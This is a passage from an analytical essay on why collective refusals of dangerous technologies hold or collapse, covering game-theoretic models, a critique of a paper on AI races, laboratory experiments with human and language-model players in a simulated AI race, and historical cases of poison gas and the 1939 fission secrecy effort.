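The chance that all rivals refuse depends heavily on whether they decide independently. If an actor thinks each of nine rivals is 90 per cent likely to refuse, that chance is only 39 per cent if their decisions are independent. It could be as high as 90 per cent if they all respond to the same events in the same way. An inspection system that reassures everyone at once could link their decisions, as could membership of a bloc, since nine states that act as one count as a single rival.

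A collective refusal becomes less likely to hold as time passes, just as it does when more actors are involved. If each of two actors has a 0.5 per cent chance of defecting in any year, their refusal has an 82 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. With ten such actors, the chance is 37 per cent. This assumes that the risk stays constant, which may be too pessimistic for states that have dismantled their programmes and too optimistic for a technology that keeps getting cheaper.

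### When one breach leads to others

A collective refusal may survive one adopter who does only limited damage. Schelling studies such cases by plotting the payoff from each of two choices against the number of other people who choose one of them. He assumes at first that everyone has the same payoffs and that it matters how many people make each choice, but not who they are.

In a simple model, ten states each choose whether to adopt a technology or refuse it. A graph plots a state's payoff from each choice against the number of other states that have adopted, from zero to nine. Both lines slope downwards because each adoption makes every other state worse off. The payoff from refusing starts at 10 and falls by 2 with each adopter, while the payoff from adopting starts at 6.5 and falls by 1. The lines cross at 3.5 adopters.

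| Other states that have adopted | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | −8 | −2.5 |

To the left of the crossing, a state does better by refusing, and to the right, by adopting. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where all ten states refuse and one where all ten adopt, and every state prefers the first. The crossing is unstable because a small move away from it in either direction gives more states a reason to move the same way.

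A single defector does not start a cascade in this example. With one adopter, the other nine states still get more by refusing (8) than by adopting (5.5), and the defector gets 6.5 but would get 10 if it went back to refusing. Five defectors are enough to start a cascade, because each remaining state would get 0 by refusing and 1.5 by adopting, and each further adoption widens that gap. With exactly four, the six refusers would rather adopt and the four adopters would rather go back to refusing, so the outcome depends on who moves first. If no state can reverse its adoption, four defectors are enough to start a cascade.

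If each adopter reduced a refuser's payoff by 5 instead of 2, the lines would cross before the first adopter. After one breach, a state that kept refusing would get 5 and a state that followed would get 5.5, so all the others would follow. A decisive technology can create similar payoffs, because a refuser may lose almost everything when the first rival adopts. But a cascade also requires that followers can still gain by adopting. If they can no longer catch up with the first adopter, the refusal ends with a single adopter and no cascade. Long chains of adoption are more likely when the first mover gains a serious advantage that others can still match.

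Schelling then lets people differ in how many others must act before they join in. Hila illustrates this with a party where nobody is dancing. One bold guest starts and brings in a second, and the two bring in others who would not have joined just one.

Suppose that one of ten states will adopt the technology whatever happens, a second will adopt once one state has done so, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. The first adoption then leads all ten to adopt. If the second state instead waits for two others, nobody follows the first. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters falls from ten to one. A survey could therefore show that most governments are firmly committed to a refusal without showing whether the most nervous ones would respond to a single breach, which matters most.

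In a footnote, Schelling applies his crossing curves to weapons. A person may want to carry a gun only if many others do, and Schelling asks whether the same might be true of nations and nuclear weapons. If weapons are hidden, nobody knows how many others are armed, so nobody knows which side of the crossing they are on. He thinks it more likely that secrecy changes the payoffs themselves and may turn the situation into a prisoner's dilemma. Reliable weapons checks could therefore help even where banning the weapons was impossible.

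The curves also show how many states would have to give up the technology together to restore refusal. If all ten have adopted it but can still give it up, each gets −2.5. Four that gave it up together would get −2 each, which is slightly better, but any one of them would gain by adopting again. Seven could keep refusing without further enforcement, and the other three would then prefer to join them. Schelling describes how people may stay trapped in the worse equilibrium because each is waiting for enough others to switch.

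### Errors of judgement

A refusal can also fail even when nobody feels tempted or afraid. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who care only about the common good. Each can take a step that would affect everyone, and each relies on its own judgement about whether the step would be beneficial. They show that somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, describes five people who could each release a dangerous technology. Even if four of them correctly judge it too dangerous, the fifth can release it alone.

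The cause is a selection effect, since the actor most likely to go ahead is the one that most overestimates the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

If each actor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five actors does so is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). With fifty actors, it is about 39 per cent.

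Such errors can also make other actors afraid. If an actor in the fear case has nine well-meaning rivals, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, the probability that all of them refuse is 91 per cent, so the actor refuses too. With eleven such rivals, the probability falls below the 90 per cent threshold and the actor adopts, even though it doubts no one's motives.

The examples in Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* include leaking information about weapons technology, one country deciding to use geoengineering against climate change, and introducing rabbits to Australia. Its remedies are to decide as a group, to deliberate with others before acting, or to establish a norm of deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage actors from going ahead alone.

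The effect of these remedies depends on how actors combine their judgements. Suppose that releasing a technology has a true value of −1, and that five actors each estimate this value with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1). Each then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging release beneficial. If each acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one releases the technology is 58 per cent. If they follow a majority vote, it falls to 3 per cent. Without a vote, each could release the technology only if it estimated the benefit at more than about 0.8, which would bring the group's risk close to the 16 per cent risk of a single actor.

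A rule requiring unanimous approval can be too cautious, because it lets the most pessimistic actor decide. If release would in fact bring a benefit worth 1, a majority would approve it 97 per cent of the time, but a unanimity rule would block it 58 per cent of the time. All these figures assume independent errors. A vote helps much less if the actors share the same mistaken evidence.

Freitas-Groff objects that people may already conform enough. If they usually follow the group more than their own evidence justifies, that habit might offset the curse, and a deliberate principle of conformity could make them conform too much.

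*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a broader objection, drawing on a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every unpopular initiative. It is a weaker argument against restraint on technologies that nobody can withdraw after release, because a group can usually reverse a mistaken decision to wait.

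Preventing defection by mistake requires different measures from preventing defection by temptation. The threat of punishment has little effect on an actor that believes everyone will thank it for defecting. Sharing evidence of the dangers may change that actor's mind, but it won't stop one that already knows them and wants the prize.

### Does one diagnosis fit every race?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper from December 2025, Ali Dasdan argues that technology races belong to a general class of coordination failures. He gives five conditions: (1) there are several independent actors; (2) each either holds back or competes in a way that harms the others; (3) competing is better for each actor whatever the others do; (4) all would be better off if everyone held back; and (5) serious obstacles, such as the lack of a common authority or of any way to verify compliance,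 prevent enforcement. According to his theorem, when all five hold, universal competition is the only equilibrium, and it persists.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because the first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma and the fifth rules out the punishments that could sustain restraint in repeated play. The open question is whether a particular race meets the conditions.

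Dasdan finds that competing always pays in all ten of his cases, which include overfishing-style commons problems, climate change, bank runs and AI. But a bank run does not meet this condition, because a depositor gains by withdrawing money only if others are likely to withdraw theirs. There are therefore two equilibria, as in the assurance game. Deposit insurance helps by removing the fear that others will withdraw, so nobody needs to be punished for withdrawing. A framework that classes this case with the prisoner's dilemma may also miss refusals that need only reassurance.

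He also credits earlier work, including Schelling's, with the insight that the incentive to deviate grows with the number of actors. Schelling's 1973 article is less pessimistic, because the advantage of staying outside a restrained group can rise or fall as more people join it. In some cases, a larger population turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria by making it possible for enough people to join that joining becomes better than staying out.

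The application to AI has a similar problem. To show that everyone would be better off holding back, Dasdan argues that the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning has negative expected value. If that were also true of an actor that went ahead while the others held back, T would be below R, and competing would no longer be a dominant strategy. He could reply that the danger comes from haste and that a developer without rivals could take its time. But then his conclusion would depend on how safe a lone developer would be, which he cannot derive from his theorem.

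His assumptions about whether a decisive advantage would last are also hard to reconcile. He rates the pressure to compete in AI as extreme because falling behind would mean "irreversible loss with no possibility of recovery". But when he argues that even likely winners would prefer restraint, he says a decisive lead might be temporary, because rivals could copy, steal or independently rediscover the technology.

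Dasdan adds a Tragedy Index to compare how hard different problems are to solve. He rates each of the five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. Transformative AI scores 3,981, while climate change, bank runs and the nuclear security dilemma each score 1,000. The AI score is about four times as high, though he describes the difference as orders of magnitude. If each step doubled the rating instead of multiplying it by ten, the AI score would be only about one and a half times as high. He acknowledges that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

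In the index, a larger collective loss also raises the difficulty score for coordination. A problem can therefore score highly because failure would be terrible for everyone, including a sole adopter, even though that prospect gives the actors a strong reason to hold back.

His comparison with earlier arms control is more informative because it identifies features that observers can check. He argues that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes leave physical traces, and that armies have conventional substitutes for most uses of these weapons. AI has military and commercial value, brings prestige instead of stigma, and consists largely of software that people can copy. These are good reasons to expect AI to be harder to control, though he overstates one of them by calling AI development fundamentally unverifiable. Elsewhere he says that monitoring advanced chips may be the most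 promising intervention, but warns that more efficient methods will reduce how much hardware a developer needs.

Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence. Both sides went from using dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years. The war shows how fast adoption can spread between enemies who are already fighting, but it is weak evidence that a peacetime refusal would collapse, because neither side had been refusing to use drones.

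Dasdan's other main case is working hours. He argues that competition prevents firms from turning higher productivity into shorter hours, and that this problem has the same mathematical structure as the AI race. Yet Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800. He treats the German figure as a costly and partial success, since Keynes predicted a working week equivalent to about 780 hours a year. Longer American hours are like an extra cow on the commons, because German workers still keep the benefit of their shorter hours. If one rival adopts a decisive technology, the states that refused it don't keep even a partial success.

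Dasdan predicts that voluntary pauses in AI development will either not happen or collapse quickly, and he would consider his framework falsified if the major developers verifiably and voluntarily paused for at least twelve months. Such a pause would show that restraint is possible. A failed pause, however, would not show that he had identified the right game, because developers can abandon a pause out of fear as easily as out of temptation.

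## Controlled experiments with human and AI players

In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they know whether players who defected were in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a race to be first. When companies abandon a real pause, outsiders have to guess which of these games they were playing.

### Taking the money first

Preemption theory predicts that people will seize an opportunity too early if waiting lets someone else take it. A well-known test is the centipede game, but most people who play it wait for a while.

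Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes a version with four moves. Two players, Red and Blue, start with one pot of 40 cents and another of 10 cents. Red can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves Blue the smaller one. Red can also pass, which doubles both pots and gives Blue the same choice.

| Turn | Player who decides | That player's payoff from taking | The other player's payoff |
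|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 2 | Blue | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| 3 | Red | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | Blue | $3.20 | $0.80 |

If nobody takes the money, Red gets $6.40 and Blue gets $1.60. Blue should therefore take it on turn 4, because $3.20 is more than $1.60. Red can foresee this and should take it on turn 3, since waiting would leave Red with only 80 cents. The same reasoning applies to turns 2 and 1, so Red should take the 40 cents at once.

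In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) found that players rarely took the money on the first move. They tested 138 students from two Californian colleges, who played for cash and never met the same opponent twice. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, an online teaching guide, the first player took the money immediately in 7 per cent of the four-move games and 1 per cent of the six-move games. One student took it at every opportunity, and nine never took it. But most games ended after one or two passes, and later games ended sooner, because students who had lost out began to take the money earlier.

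Passing risks little money in this game. If Red passes on turn 1 and Blue takes the money, Red gets 20 cents instead of 40. If Blue passes too, Red can take $1.60. Passing therefore earns Red more on average if the chance that Blue will also pass is above one in seven. The threshold is the same for the player moving on turns 2 and 3. If Red lost a dollar when Blue took the money, instead of getting 20 cents, the chance would have to be above 54 per cent.

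McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players suspect a few of their opponents of being altruists, so a selfish player can gain by passing at first to seem like an altruist. This explanation failed in a second set of experiments, in which the two pots started out equal and each pass only moved money from one to the other. Passing did not increase the total, so even an altruist had no reason to pass, but more than half the games still went beyond the first move, though all of them ended early. McKelvey, Palfrey and their student Mark Fey then proposed that players make mistakes, and that others sometimes pass in the hope of exploiting those mistakes.

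*On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that a later group of players moved somewhat faster towards the early exit that theory predicts. Some of the patience in the original game may therefore have been error, which people can unlearn.

People race much harder when the loser gets nothing. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) offered 72 players an investment whose value moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second. The value tended to rise, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. A player who invested received the current value minus a private cost of between 50 and 80. Each player did this alone for ten periods, then for 25 periods in groups of three where the first to invest took everything.

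In theory, a player with a cost of 60 who is alone should wait until the value reaches 90 or 108, depending on how the value moves and how likely it is to vanish. With n rivals, the player should invest when the profit reaches roughly

(80 − cost)/(n + 1).

With two rivals, the target is about 7, so the player invests at 67. A higher target would bring more profit but give a rival with a lower cost more time to invest first. With nine rivals, the target would fall to 2.

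The players came close to these predictions. They invested at much lower values in groups than alone, and the player with the lowest cost usually won. As predicted, changing how the value moved had a large effect on lone players and little effect on groups. In the published version, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) again report that competition drastically lowered the value at which people invested.

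In the centipede game, both pots grow with every pass, so even the loser is better off after a long game, whereas the losers in the investment game get nothing however long everyone waits. A technology race that gives the winner a decisive advantage is more like the investment game, but neither experiment includes a danger to everyone. The three investors would gain nothing by all refusing to invest, so the investment game shows how early people defect when collective refusal has no benefit.

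### Restraint in groups

A group can also fail even when no member gains by defecting. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play a weakest-link game. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

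A student who chose 1 while the others all chose 7 would earn 60 cents less than by choosing 7, so students had no temptation to defect. But by the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1, and the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups. When students played the same game in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

The belief threshold explains much of this difference. For a student choosing between 7 and 1, 7 is better only if the chance that everyone else picks 7 is above one half. In a pair, that means 50 per cent confidence in one person, but in a group of 16 whose members decide independently, it means 95.5 per cent confidence in each of the 15 others. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) also attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about each other, and models how they adapt from round to round.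 The students could not talk, however, and could punish a low choice only by choosing a low number too.

Pairs can punish each other more precisely when they repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied 266 New York University students who played many of these repeated matches for money, each with a new partner. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48. After each round, the match continued with probability one half or three quarters, which serves as the discount factor δ.

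In theory, a grim trigger can sustain cooperation in five of these six versions. The table gives the belief threshold in each for a player choosing between a grim trigger and constant defection.

| Chance of another round | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None: defecting always pays | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Cooperation grew with experience where the threshold was lowest. It stayed low where the threshold was 0.72 or 0.81, even though cooperation was an equilibrium there too. So players needed both a credible threat of punishment and a threshold low enough for them to risk cooperating with a stranger.

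Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can punish defection. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012), pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choice at any moment, earning money continuously. They typically cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, so that a defector had 7.5 seconds before the other player could respond, they cooperated less than half as much. When they had only one choice for the whole minute, cooperation almost disappeared. With one-second rounds, cooperation returned nearly to the continuous level.

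This is good evidence for the response-lag theory because the experiment changed only the reply time. But the defector gained at a steady rate, and only until the other player responded. A player that could secure a permanent lead during the lag would have a much stronger reason to defect.

Shared danger can support restraint too, but people may not know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, gave each member of a ten-person group 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten cost 10 cents each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member 5 cents. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Members could make nonbinding pledges before contributing.

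In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten members had agreed to contribute 15 each, a member who kept back five expensive chips would save €4.75 but lose €15. Contributing 15 chips each is therefore an equilibrium, and so is contributing nothing. In a second version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, so each chip above 100 reduced the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. Each of these chips cost the contributor €1 and returned 20 cents to them, 15 from the lower risk plus the usual 5, but it was worth €2 to the ten members together.

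Uncertainty about the threshold thus turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, even if they did not know how large it would be, but cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the threshold. People who fear a disaster may still fail to prevent it if none of them believes that their own contribution will make the difference. The same problem could affect laboratories that agree AI is dangerous but do not know which further step would cross the threshold. It applies less to a technology that could cause a disaster as soon as one actor adopts it.

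### An AI race between people

The experiment that most resembles competition between AI companies is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each person played a company racing one rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

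Unsafe development earned 1.4 points more per round than safe development, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Everyone who finished also received a fixed £2.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the player had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The three treatments differed only in this maximum.

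Two players who are always safe share the prize and earn 1 point a round, so each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. Two who are always unsafe earn 2 points a round, so each expects 68(1 − r), where r is the maximum risk. Joint safety is therefore worth more when r is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent, but it can still be unstable. A player who is always unsafe against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 points a round, for an expected total of 121.6(1 − r), while the rival earns 0.6 a round, for a total of 5.4.

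| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None: racing always pays |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.03 |

At 10 per cent, both players do better by racing. Between 13 and about 51 per cent, a range none of the treatments covered, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, it is an assurance game. At 90 per cent, a player would prefer safety if they saw just a 3 per cent chance that the rival was always safe.

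Players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time whether the risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would choose safe development more often at the higher risk. In a treatment the researchers added later, with a risk of 10 per cent, the rate was 64 per cent. They had also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

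One possible reason is that players could mix safe and unsafe rounds. Suppose a player is unsafe in the first round and safe in the next eight, against a rival who never reacts. The player wins the whole prize by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent treatment, the risk of a setback is only 10 per cent, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. If the rival copies the unsafe move a round later, the race is level again and the first player expects only 54. Safety therefore depends on rivals responding quickly, because a player can gain from a single unsafe round against someone who always plays safe.

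People tended to copy each other. For a player who had just been safe and was in an average race position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe rather than safe. Fernández Domingos and Han compare this with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. They note that Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of repeated-game experiments found many players using similar rules.

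The link between trailing and unsafe choices, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated pattern is reversed, and those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and warn against interpreting them as causal.

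The design also omits the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, which drives many real races. Only a player who wins or ties faces the danger, and the loser keeps everything earned along the way. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent treatment, a player who is always unsafe against a rival who starts safe and then copies expects about 12 points, while the rival finishes half a step behind and gets 16.6. Losing can thus be better than winning, whereas a state that fears a decisive advantage expects losing to be the worst outcome. Players also could not harm a rival by being careless or refuse to race.

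### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the human players with seven language models that played the same race. The table shows how often the human players and six of the models chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
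| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as the human players but played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move, the opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for humans and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Unlike the human players, Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk, which is close to the best strategy, given the payoffs, for a player choosing between always playing safe and always playing unsafe.

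People also differed from each other much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and humans used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. A simulation in which every player is a copy of one model could therefore miss the unusually nervous or aggressive player who starts a cascade.

A model may choose a move without having followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on how well it understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and correctly calculated expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the race may not have made the same errors, but their choices alone don't show that they understood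 the incentives.

Instructions had a much larger effect than the risk of a setback. In a separate experiment, Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models as more or less willing to take risks. The boldest description produced a rate of unsafe choices between 50 and 98 percentage points higher than the most cautious one, depending on the model. A model's behavior in such a race therefore depends heavily on its operator's instructions. Among the human players, measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how they played, but the comparison is inexact because only the models were told what attitude to take toward risk.

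Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe decisions 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of rivals grew.

They caution that these races do not isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs change with the number of players. The rules make the problem easy to see. With N players, each gets 4/N − 1 points a round if all are safe and 4/N if all are unsafe, and a tie divides the prize among them all. Over nine rounds, joint safety is therefore worth more than joint racing only above these levels of maximum risk:

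| Players | Each player's total if all are safe | Each player's total if all are unsafe, before any setback | Risk above which joint safety pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 68 | 13% |
| 3 | 36.3 | 45.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 25 | 34 | 26% |
| 5 | 18.2 | 27.2 | 33% |

Adding players thus lowers the value of joint safety relative to racing, and also gives each player more rivals to trust. An experiment on group size would need to hold that relative value constant.

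### Leaving TikTok alone or together

Researchers invented the payoffs in all these games. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) instead measured what a real technology was worth to its users. They asked more than a thousand American college students about deactivating their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. Some answers had real consequences, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

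Users wanted to be paid an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Students without accounts would have paid even more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. Many people were using a product they would have preferred nobody to have, because being the only one without it was worse.

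If having an account counts as adopting, the TikTok figures put P − S at $59 and R − P at $28. They do not show whether T is above R, which depends on whether a student would want to return after everyone else had left. If students would want to return, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need an enforced ban. If not, they are in an assurance game and need only to leave together, though that might still take a lot of trust. For example, if staying away with everyone else were worth $10 more than being the only one to return, the belief threshold would be 59/69, or about 0.86.

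The study supports the idea that people may keep using a technology they would rather give up together. But the students already used TikTok, so the study shows how hard it is to restore a collective refusal rather than how one first breaks down. It also differs from a technology race because a student who returned to TikTok early would gain no lasting power over the others.

### Stakes that no laboratory can offer

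No player in any of these experiments could end the game for everyone. A student who took the money in the centipede game ended one match, and the loser started another with a new opponent minutes later. A defector in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment could spoil only the current match. The loser of the AI race missed out on a £2 prize but kept the fixed payment. Researchers can't ethically let one participant ruin another, so the sucker's payoff, S, never falls as far as it might for a state whose rival gains a decisive advantage.

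These experiments are therefore most useful for studying mistakes, mistrust and punishment at modest stakes. Larger stakes could make people more careful if a disaster would hurt everyone, or quicker to defect if falling behind would be permanent. In the centipede game, which has no shared danger, players defected earlier when the stakes were higher. When McKelvey and Palfrey raised the payoffs, the first player took the money on the first turn in 15 per cent of games, about twice the rate in the four-move version with ordinary payoffs.

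## Historical cases: weapons and research that states and scientists agreed to forgo

Governments and scientists have several times agreed, or tried to agree, to forgo a weapon or a line of research, with stakes that no laboratory experiment can reproduce. In each case we can ask who refused, what the first defector expected to gain, what it gained, and whether the refusal held, collapsed or was later restored. What counts as adopting a technology varies from case to case. Armies that refused to use gas still stockpiled it, and physicists who refused to publish their results continued their experiments.

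### Poison gas

In 1899 the powers meeting at The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases (*Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, International Committee of the Red Cross). The promise applied only to wars between the parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side. Britain did not join until August 1907, according to a letter in its foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907), and the United States never joined. The American naval delegate in 1899, Alfred Mahan, objected that no such shell existed yet, so nobody could say whether it was crueller than other weapons. Because none of the powers had the weapon, the promise became a real refusal only as their chemical industries grew.

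On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, the German army released chlorine upwind of French and Algerian troops. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, wanted to test the weapon and to distract from the troops he was moving to the Eastern Front. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army in the west, had warned that the Allies would copy the method and that the prevailing wind would favour them. The German government argued that it had not broken the Declaration because its troops had released the gas from containers instead of firing it in shells. Both sides had experimented with tear gas before the attack, so their commitment to forgo gas was already weaker than the Declaration's text suggests.

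The gas Germany released at Ypres in April 1915 opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it. Their monopoly lasted five months, until the British used gas at Loos on 25 September, and gained them a few kilometres. By the end of the war all the main armies used gas routinely. It is commonly estimated to have killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly one per cent of the war's military dead. Germany might have gained much more if it had prepared a full offensive to follow the first cloud, so Ypres does not rule out the possibility that a surprise weapon could be decisive.

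The Geneva Protocol of 1925 revived the refusal in a different form. It banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but allowed states to own them, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind, in effect adding a trigger strategy to the treaty. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against an enemy that could not retaliate with gas. In Europe during the Second World War, the major armies held large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them on the battlefield, though the Nazi regime murdered prisoners in gas chambers.

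German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but Germany did not know it had a monopoly. In 1943 one of its leading industrial chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. This mistaken belief may have helped to preserve the collective refusal to use gas. Fear of retaliation would not have preserved it in every situation, however, because Britain planned to use gas against German troops on British beaches if they invaded in 1940.

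### The fission results of 1939

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise a refusal among scientists before any government was involved. He had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits causes others to split, might make enormous bombs possible. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his idea was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

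*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. When news arrived in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split, Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

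Physicists did not yet know whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, which was the important question. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was working on the same problem. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes telling Joliot that nothing should be published if neutrons did emerge. The letter was vaguer in Weart's summary. Szilard raised the possibility of secrecy, said that nobody had reached a decision, and promised to cable if anyone did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy.

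When no cable came for eight weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons. They believed they were racing laboratories everywhere, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

Meanwhile, German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard had persuaded the Columbia group to delay its own papers. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, an American group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

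Joliot's team called the proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late, because they had seen an American news report that seemed to announce the crucial finding. Szilard replied that the report concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish, and on 7 April his team sent off an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The Columbia group then gave up and published too.

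The US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, attributes the collapse largely to Joliot's refusal. Weart's evidence shows that Joliot refused partly because he believed in open science and his team needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power research. The team also did not believe that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They doubted that privately circulated papers could be kept out of German and Soviet hands, and they thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. The desire for priority tempted them to publish, but most of their other reasons lowered either their confidence in other scientists or the value they placed on joint silence. A cable from Fermi or Bohr in February might have changed both.

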